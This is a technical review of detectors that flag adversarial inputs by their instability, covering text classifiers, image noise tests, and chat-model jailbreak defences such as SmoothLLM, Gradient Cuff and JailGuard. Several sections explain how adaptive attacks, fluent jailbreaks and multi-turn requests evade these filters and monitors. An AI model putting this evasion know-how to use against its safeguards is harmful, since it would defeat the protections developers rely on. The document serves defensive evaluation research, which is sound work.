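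These results are the nearest text research has come to separating closeness to the boundary from curvature. If only closeness mattered, a text well past the boundary would be as stable as an ordinary one. An appendix to the paper gives results for the masking score alone. The table compares it with a detector that uses only the model's confidence, again for TextFooler and BERT at a 10% false alarm rate.

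| Data | Confidence only, ordinary attack | Confidence only, far-boundary | Random masking, ordinary attack | Random masking, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 64.0% | 31.2% | 60.6% | 55.4% |
| AG News | 95.2% | 82.0% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Yelp | 73.9% | 66.0% | 76.3% | 70.1% |
| SNLI | 56.7% | 26.8% | 59.6% | 31.6% |

The masking score lost little on three of the four datasets. It also caught more far-boundary texts than confidence did in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. An adversarial text's score can therefore remain unstable after the text has moved away from the boundary, so closeness to the boundary can't fully explain the instability.

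This evidence is weaker than it first seems, however, because the far-boundary test doesn't fully remove the confidence clue. If far-boundary and ordinary texts had the same confidence, a detector that used only confidence would catch 10% of the adversarial texts, but on AG News it caught 82%. Yin and colleagues matched average confidence, which can hide large differences. For example, most ordinary texts might have a confidence above 0.99, with a few doubtful ones pulling down the average, while the far-boundary texts cluster just above 0.9. With two classes, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a margin of 2.2 between the scores, and 0.999 to 6.9. A "far-boundary" text may therefore be much closer to the boundary than a typical ordinary text.

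The masking score also partly measures confidence. It averages the probability after masking, not the change in probability, so a text that starts with low confidence gets a high score even if masking has no effect on it. The results for RoBERTa on AG News are more convincing because the far-boundary attack cut detection by confidence alone from 93.5% to 30.5%, while the masking score still caught 88.4%. For RoBERTa on SST-2, however, both methods caught about 55%.

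SNLI is the clear exception, since the masking score fell there almost as far as confidence did. Yin and colleagues suggest that the task needs a more sophisticated way of making altered copies. The sentences average only about eight words, so masking 10% of them changes very little. The score that comes from switching off internal units fell only from 65.1% to 60.2% on the same texts. Something about these texts was evidently still unstable, although random masking didn't reveal it. (Yin and colleagues in fact computed this second score on lightly masked copies, so it doesn't test the model's internal stability alone.)

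These results don't favour the curvature explanation in particular, because unusual wording could also produce them. A longer search moves the text further from the boundary but does not make it more natural. Yin and colleagues also tested a detector that flags texts to which the language model GPT-2 assigns low probability. For both word-substitution attacks, on all four datasets, it caught more of the far-boundary texts than of the ordinary adversarial ones. With TextFooler on SST-2, its detection rate rose from 31.2% to 41.9%. Yoo and colleagues saw the same pattern with their stronger attacks. The far-boundary texts therefore seem more oddly worded, though crowdworkers hardly noticed, and this may be why their scores stay unstable.

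### The noise test for images

Image research has taken this question further by testing detectors against attacks designed to evade them. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) presents a detector that assumes adversarial images respond differently to random noise. The detector adds noise to an image many times and measures how much, on average, each other class's score rises relative to the predicted class's score. If the rise for one class is larger than normal, the detector flags the image and predicts that class as the true label. Against PGD, it caught 99.1% of adversarial images on one CIFAR-10 network and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean images. On five ImageNet networks, it caught at least 99.6% of adversarial images.

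Roth and colleagues also checked whether closeness to the boundary could explain this. They drew a straight line from each original image to its adversarial version and found that the label changed 43% of the way along, on average. They then used DeepFool to estimate the distance to the nearest boundary, which averaged 0.27 for the original images and 0.37 for the adversarial ones. Because the adversarial images were slightly further from a boundary, Roth and colleagues rule out a simple difference in distance as the reason their test works.

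This is good evidence against the closeness explanation for PGD, which keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, but it doesn't show that the boundary is sharply curved around the adversarial images. If the boundary were flat, the two distances would be in the same ratio as the two parts of the line, 57 to 43, or 1.33. The measured ratio is 1.37. If the boundary curled tightly around the adversarial images, their distance to it would be shorter than the one measured. But these figures are averages, and DeepFool can overestimate distances. A slight bend shared among thousands of directions could also affect noisy copies without changing the shortest distance much.

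Roth and colleagues describe adversarial images as lying in cones, surrounded by the original class. When they averaged the classifier's output over many slices through the space around the images, the original class became more probable on both sides of the adversarial image. But when they added noise to adversarial images, the original class never became the most probable. Their test therefore detects an unstable score, even though the label may be quite stable.

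Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, offer a simpler explanation. An image can fail the noise test because noise often changes its label, which is typical of images just across a boundary, or because its confidence was abnormally high and noise lowers it. Suppose noise cuts the predicted class's lead from 10 points to 9 for an ordinary image, and from 30 to 20 for an adversarial one. The adversarial image's score has changed ten times as much, yet its label is further from changing. The detector therefore responds to where a particular attack stops. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation produce images of the first kind, and PGD produces images of the second kind.

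Roth and colleagues tested an attack that took their noise into account, and their noise test still caught between 71% and 81% of its images, with false alarms for 3% to 5% of clean ones. Within months, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, produced adversarial images whose scores, with and without noise, resembled those of ordinary images, making them nearly as stable under noise. The noise test caught at most 2.2% of them with 5% false alarms, although the attack had the same limit of 8/255 on changes to each pixel value.

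Hosseini and colleagues then retrained the detector on the new images. It caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% of the images from a further attack aimed at the retrained detector. They repeated this cycle of attack and retraining 25 times. The final detector caught 83.1% of images from the earlier attack and 2.9% from a new attack aimed at it. Its false-alarm rate was 5%, so it was more likely to flag an ordinary image than one from the new attack.

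Tramèr and colleagues independently defeated the noise test. Their attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the images. They also examined a 2019 detector by Hu and colleagues that combines two checks. An image passes only if the classifier's output probabilities change little when noise is added and the image is reasonably close to a boundary, as ordinary images are. The first check should catch attacks that stop too early, and the second should catch those that go too far. Tramèr and colleagues still found images that passed both, reducing detection to zero and the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet.

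These results show that adversarial images need not be unstable under noise. Some may well lie in sharply curved pockets, but within the same limit on pixel changes there are others that noise hardly affects, and an attacker can choose those. This is less certain for text, because a text attack can only swap whole words and might often run out of options before it finds a text that is both misclassified and stable.

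The classifier may matter too. Tramèr and colleagues point out that it is harder to imitate another class's scores on an adversarially trained model, and they leave open how well the noise test would work on such a model. In their study, a defence built from adversarially trained detectors remained partly effective. With 5% false alarms, its accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37% in one version and from 30% to 11% in another.

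### How recent detectors were tested

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. It compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. In both cases, the result means little if the designers could adjust their system afterwards.

Adaptive tests have become normal for image defences. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no one ran them in 2017, but a third of new defences had them in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They also weakened or defeated all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, although most of these defences had already been through an adaptive test. Running such a test is therefore not enough, because the designers of a defence may not find the best attack on it.

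Some newer work has returned to testing detectors against standard attacks. In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) assume that adversarial images lie in steep, narrow parts of the loss landscape, because attacks push them just across the decision boundary. For each image, their detector computes how the loss would change with the weights of the network's last layer. It adds this list of numbers to a reference set from ordinary images and estimates how many dimensions the enlarged set occupies. The detector flags the image if the estimate falls outside the usual range. On CIFAR-10, GradID caught between 92.7% and 100% of the images from five standard attacks, well ahead of ten older detectors. Razmjoo and colleagues focused on non-adaptive attacks and left adaptive ones to future work.

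Two other features of GradID make its results hard to interpret. The normal range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of clean images, which suggests that about 20% of clean images would cause false alarms, though the paper doesn't report the rate. The method also computes the loss for the true label, which a detector in use wouldn't know. For an adversarial image, that loss is large simply because the classifier is wrong. If Razmjoo and colleagues used true labels in their tests, they indirectly gave the detector information about which images were adversarial.

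Text detectors have also been tested mostly on standard attacks. Tuck and Verma tested GPS on three of them and grouped the adversarial texts by the number of altered words. Their gradient ranking still found those words in heavily edited texts, where attention-based rankings did worse. But a classifier can still have low confidence on a heavily edited text, so this result doesn't replace a far-boundary test. In *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) mask words, fill the gaps with a language model, and check how the classifier's output changes. They tested 48 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack, using four standard attacks.

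A brief search found no adaptive test of a text detector based on instability, though one may exist. The test by Yoo and colleagues comes close, but it is a test of RDE, which measures how typical a text's embedding is rather than how stable it is. The far-boundary attack isn't adaptive for ADDMU because it raises confidence on the unmasked text and ignores what happens when words are masked, which is what ADDMU measures.

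### What a fair evaluation needs

A fair test of instability would first pair each adversarial text with an ordinary text that the classifier labels with almost the same confidence. Researchers could check the matching with a detector that uses only confidence, which should do no better than chance. Adversarial texts far from the boundary would be easier to match, because few ordinary texts have a confidence as low as 57%. Researchers could also repeat the test at several confidence thresholds, such as 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, to see whether instability fades as confidence rises. People should relabel the adversarial texts, so that those whose meaning has changed don't count as missed attacks.

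Random masking is a useful baseline for detectors that choose which words to disturb. ADDMU's masking score needs no gradients, no ranking of words and no training on adversarial texts. If a more elaborate detector can't beat it on far-boundary texts, the added complexity adds little. Researchers should also apply the same random masks to edited texts that kept their label, to control for unusual wording.

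The adaptive attack should come last, after the designers have finalized the detector and its threshold, and preferably from people who want the attack to succeed. If the designers then retrain the detector, they need a new attack. Hosseini and colleagues' final detector would have looked strong, at 83.1%, if they had tested it only on images from the earlier attack.

Finally, the test should reflect how rare attacks are. Yin and colleagues' test sets are half adversarial, but most services receive far more ordinary texts than adversarial ones. Suppose a detector catches 85% of adversarial texts and wrongly flags 15% of ordinary ones. This is roughly what 85% accuracy means if the errors are evenly divided between the two kinds of text. If 1 input in 100 is adversarial, 10,000 inputs contain 100 adversarial texts and 9,900 ordinary ones. The detector flags 85 of the adversarial texts and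 1,485 of the ordinary ones, so only about 5% of its alarms are correct, compared with 85% on a test set that is half adversarial.

With the same share of attacks, about 9% of ADDMU's alarms would be correct for far-boundary TextFooler examples on AG News, its best result on such examples with BERT. Real inputs would also include failed attacks, which Yoo and colleagues say their main experiments, like most others, discard. TextFooler queried the model an average of 476 times for each Yelp review it attacked, and a detector on a live service would have to judge every query.

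A detector that catches 85% of attacks would need a false-alarm rate below 0.9% for half of its alarms to be correct. The noise test for images detected 99.1% of PGD attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, so about 83% of its alarms would have been correct. Against the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for it, all of its alarms would have been false.

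## Defences for chat models that assume unstable prompts

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so each prompt can be treated as having one of two labels, "refuse" or "comply". A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Several defences rely on the same assumption as the detectors for adversarial text, that jailbreaks are unstable and a small disturbance should make the model refuse again. But the label is less definite than a film review's, because a chat model picks its words partly at random and may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time.

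### Voting over altered copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues presented SmoothLLM, the best-known of these defences, in October 2023 and revised it in June 2024. They designed it mainly against GCG, an attack that adds a string of characters, called an adversarial suffix, to the end of a harmful request. GCG uses a model's gradients to find the suffix, which usually looks like gibberish.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fraction q of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a simple test labels each answer as jailbroken or not. SmoothLLM then takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers that agree with it.

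The guarantee rests on the assumption that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if k or more of the suffix's characters change and succeeds otherwise. If α is the chance that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, the chance that the vote blocks the attack is

P = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N, and the sum runs from t = N/2, rounded up, to N.

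In Robey and colleagues' experiments, the average attack prompt for the model Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With q at 10%, SmoothLLM changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. Suppose the attack fails if at least eight suffix characters change. One altered copy then blocks the attack 78% of the time, allowing for the 1% of replacements that match the original character. Two copies block it 95% of the time, because a tie counts as a block. Ten copies block it 99% of the time.

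The published formula for α mistakenly uses the number of ways to choose positions from the 16 changed characters instead of from the 95 characters in the suffix. The printed formula would give an α below 0.00002 in this example, which would make the guarantee worthless.

The vote makes the more common outcome even more likely, so it can also help the attacker. If the attack fails on only 20% of the altered copies, a vote over ten copies blocks it 3% of the time.

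### Results on older models

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on Vicuna and Llama 2, two open models from 2023. Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies of the prompt, with scattered characters replaced in each, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. With two copies, it fell to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. An adaptive attack, optimised against a stand-in for SmoothLLM, did no better than ordinary GCG.

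SmoothLLM was weaker against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in fluent prose until the target complies. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but reduced the rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

Changing characters also makes ordinary questions harder to answer. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues suggest avoiding this loss by answering the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. But as described, that rule would give an attacker the unprotected answer whenever the vote had blocked the attack. They report that the rule preserved robustness, so the description probably leaves something out.

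### Testing k-instability directly

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked whether attacks really stop working after a fixed number of character changes. They ran GCG and PAIR on Vicuna and Llama 2 and found that success falls steadily and then levels off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered replacements, they fitted the curve

success rate ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

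where k is the number of changed characters. The success rate falls from about 31% with no changes to 4.4% after six, and never goes below 1.3%. PAIR's success fell more slowly and levelled off higher.

They therefore replace k-instability with a weaker condition, under which an attack with k or more changes still succeeds with probability at most ε. Their formula also counts the suffix positions correctly. In their example, k is 6, ε is 0.05, and they aim to block at least 95% of attacks. They recommend ten copies, but by their formula two would block 99.5%.

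This guarantee is too optimistic if some attacks survive changes more often than others. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε as an average over many prompts, but the vote on each prompt depends on how likely that particular attack is to survive a change. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive every change and the rest survive none. The average is still 5%, but adding copies doesn't stop the suffixes that always survive, so the defence blocks at most 95% of attacks.

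### Measuring slope and disagreement

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) disturbs the prompt's embeddings instead of its characters. It first has the model answer the prompt ten times, and rejects the prompt if more than half of the answers are refusals. Otherwise, it adds the same small random vector to every token's embedding, collects ten more answers, and records how much the share of refusals changes. It does this for ten random vectors to estimate the slope of the refusal share, and rejects the prompt if the slope is too steep. A prompt that passes the first check therefore requires 110 answers in total.

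Across six kinds of attack, Gradient Cuff rejected 88.3% of jailbreak prompts on Llama 2 and 74.3% on Vicuna. It also wrongly rejected 2.2% and 3.4% of ordinary prompts. The first step alone rejected 69.8% and 29.6% of jailbreak prompts, so checking the slope added 18.5 and 44.7 percentage points. In the same tests, SmoothLLM stopped 76.3% and 41.3%. When Hu and colleagues adapted the PAIR attack to Gradient Cuff, the share rejected on Vicuna fell from 69.4% to 35.6%, though their other adapted attacks had much less effect.

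The estimated slope partly measures how inconsistently the model responds to the same prompt. Suppose the disturbance has no effect, and the model complies with a prompt 70% of the time. The compliance rates in two batches of ten answers will still typically differ by about 0.2 by chance. Gradient Cuff divides this difference by a step size of 0.02, giving an apparent slope of about 10. If the model always complies, as it does with most ordinary questions, the batches agree and the slope is zero. A high value may therefore mean only that the prompt is close to the boundary between refusing and complying.

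*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is based on the principle that attacks are "inherently less robust" than ordinary prompts. It makes eight altered copies of a prompt, for example by inserting characters, swapping synonyms, or translating it into another language and back. It then converts the model's answers to these copies into vectors and flags the prompt if they differ too much. It also flags any prompt for which every answer is a refusal, since refusals look alike and the comparison would miss them.

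In the 2025 journal version, JailGuard detected 86.1% of 4,000 text attacks on GPT-3.5. The reported precision implies that it also flagged about 14% of the 6,000 ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 100 were an attack, only about 6% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. Zhang and colleagues chose the detection threshold using 70% of the same data, and they warn that JailGuard may perform worse on new attacks.

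SmoothLLM caught at most 45% of these attacks, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. Half of the attacks were prompt injections, which insert instructions that make a model do a different task. SmoothLLM checks for refusals, which injections don't always cause, so it may have caught most of the jailbreaks.

| Defence | What it disturbs | What it measures | Assumption about attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
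| SmoothLLM | Characters | Share of copies that still jailbreak the model | A few changed characters break them |
| Gradient Cuff | Token embeddings | How fast the refusal rate changes | The rate changes faster around them |
| JailGuard | Characters, words or whole sentences | Disagreement among the answers | Altered copies get more varied answers |

JailGuard also works best near the boundary, where the model refuses some copies of a prompt and answers others. An attack prompt that gets the model to comply with every copy is the chat model's equivalent of an adversarial example far from the boundary. The answers may then agree as well as they do for an ordinary question, in which case JailGuard misses the attack.

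*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 40 defences of this general type and points out some practical limits. Gradient Cuff needs access to the model's internals, so users of a closed model can't add it themselves. SmoothLLM and JailGuard need only the model's answers, but they cause delays because they have to wait for several.

### Fluent prompts

A harmful request in fluent language, such as one that sets up a fictional scene, has no fragile suffix, and a few misspellings don't change what it asks for. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested whether instability defences work on such prompts. They used 100 jailbreak prompts, most of them from public sources, and six recent open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

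Even without any defence, four of the six models refused every prompt, so their results provide little information about whether the defences help. The table shows the success rates for the other two models and the average for all six.

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Reword the prompt, then vote | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
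| Mask words, refill them, then vote | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Filter out improbable text | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

SmoothLLM did not bring the success rates close to zero, as it should have if these prompts were k-unstable for a small k. Voting over reworded copies also failed, which suggests that the attacks depend on the meaning of the prompt rather than on particular words.

Pratap and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt their conclusion that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe. The filter for improbable text flagged none of the prompts, so it can't have changed the outcome, yet the attack success rate on Phi-4 was 13 points lower with the filter than without it. The 14-point rise under SmoothLLM could easily be the same kind of variation between runs. It is safer to conclude that SmoothLLM gave no clear protection. The choice of model affected the attack success rate more than the choice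 of defence did.

Only Granite's improvement looks too large for such variation. Its rate fell from 56% to 28% when the model filled in masked words before the vote. But Phi-4's rate rose under the same defence. Pratap and colleagues attribute the rise to the fact that a model told to restore a fluent prompt will also restore the harmful request.

The same problem may affect newer versions of SmoothLLM. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (May 2026) adds a step that repairs the altered copies of a prompt before the model answers them. This should make ordinary prompts easier to answer, and it may not restore a gibberish suffix. But it could also restore a fluent jailbreak, because fluent text is much easier to reconstruct than gibberish.

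Theoretical guarantees have a similar gap. Maloyan proves that a model's vulnerability is at most one minus the probability that its decision stays the same when the input changes slightly. However, the proof covers only localised attacks, and for other attacks Maloyan relies on a model fitted to data.

Defences based on instability are therefore useful against machine-generated suffixes, but they aren't enough alone. Attackers can also spread a request over several turns that each look harmless. In a separate test by Pratap and colleagues, such attacks succeeded in 5% to 76% of conversations, depending on the model, even with a monitor in place to detect them. According to Wang and colleagues, defences that check prompts have moved from looking for improbable text towards judging whether a request is harmful, and more recently towards reasoning about its intent. The newer methods don't depend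 on the attack being fragile. Pratap and colleagues tested only open-weight models and did not adapt their attacks to the defences, so their results may not carry over to the strongest commercial models.

### Tokens and curvature

Gibberish suffixes may be fragile more because of tokenization than because of the shape of a decision boundary. Changing one character can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar pieces, which replaces its embedding with several others. If SmoothLLM changes 10% of the characters, it alters about 41% of five-letter words. These changes are large jumps between isolated points in the model's embedding space, so the suffixes' fragility is weak evidence of how the boundary curves near the original prompt.

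Steger, Li and colleagues (*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, 2026) show that changing how a text is split into tokens can lower a model's accuracy, even when every character stays the same. A tokeniser normally splits a given text in only one way. It might treat "revolution" as a single token, for example, although its vocabulary also allows "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". When Steger and colleagues split test questions at random, the accuracy of a Llama model with about a billion parameters fell by 29.8%. Fine-tuning on randomly split text largely prevented such losses without making the model slower to run.

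The effect depended on the task. In a larger Llama model with eight billion parameters, random splits reduced accuracy on puzzles about the letters in words from 83.8% to 72.3%. On six benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, accuracy fell by only 1.2 to 5.2 points. The model could evidently still interpret most questions, which may also be why fluent jailbreaks survive character changes. GCG instead searches for a particular sequence of tokens, and a suffix that depends on that exact sequence would be fragile regardless of the boundary's curvature.

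Steger and colleagues didn't measure whether random splits disable adversarial suffixes, so the link to SmoothLLM is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by splitting a successful suffix into different tokens without changing any characters. If the attack usually failed, its fragility would be due at least partly to its reliance on exact tokens. They could then repeat the attack on a model trained with random splits. Suffixes that work on such a model might survive character changes better, which would make SmoothLLM less effective.

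None of the three defences provides evidence that jailbreaks lie in highly curved regions. SmoothLLM and JailGuard measure the effects of large, discrete changes to the prompt, and Gradient Cuff estimates a slope. Closeness to the boundary could explain much of what all three detect. Ruling that out would require a matched control, as it would for the detectors for adversarial text. The control here would be a set of harmless but borderline requests that the model refuses about as often as it refuses the jailbreaks.
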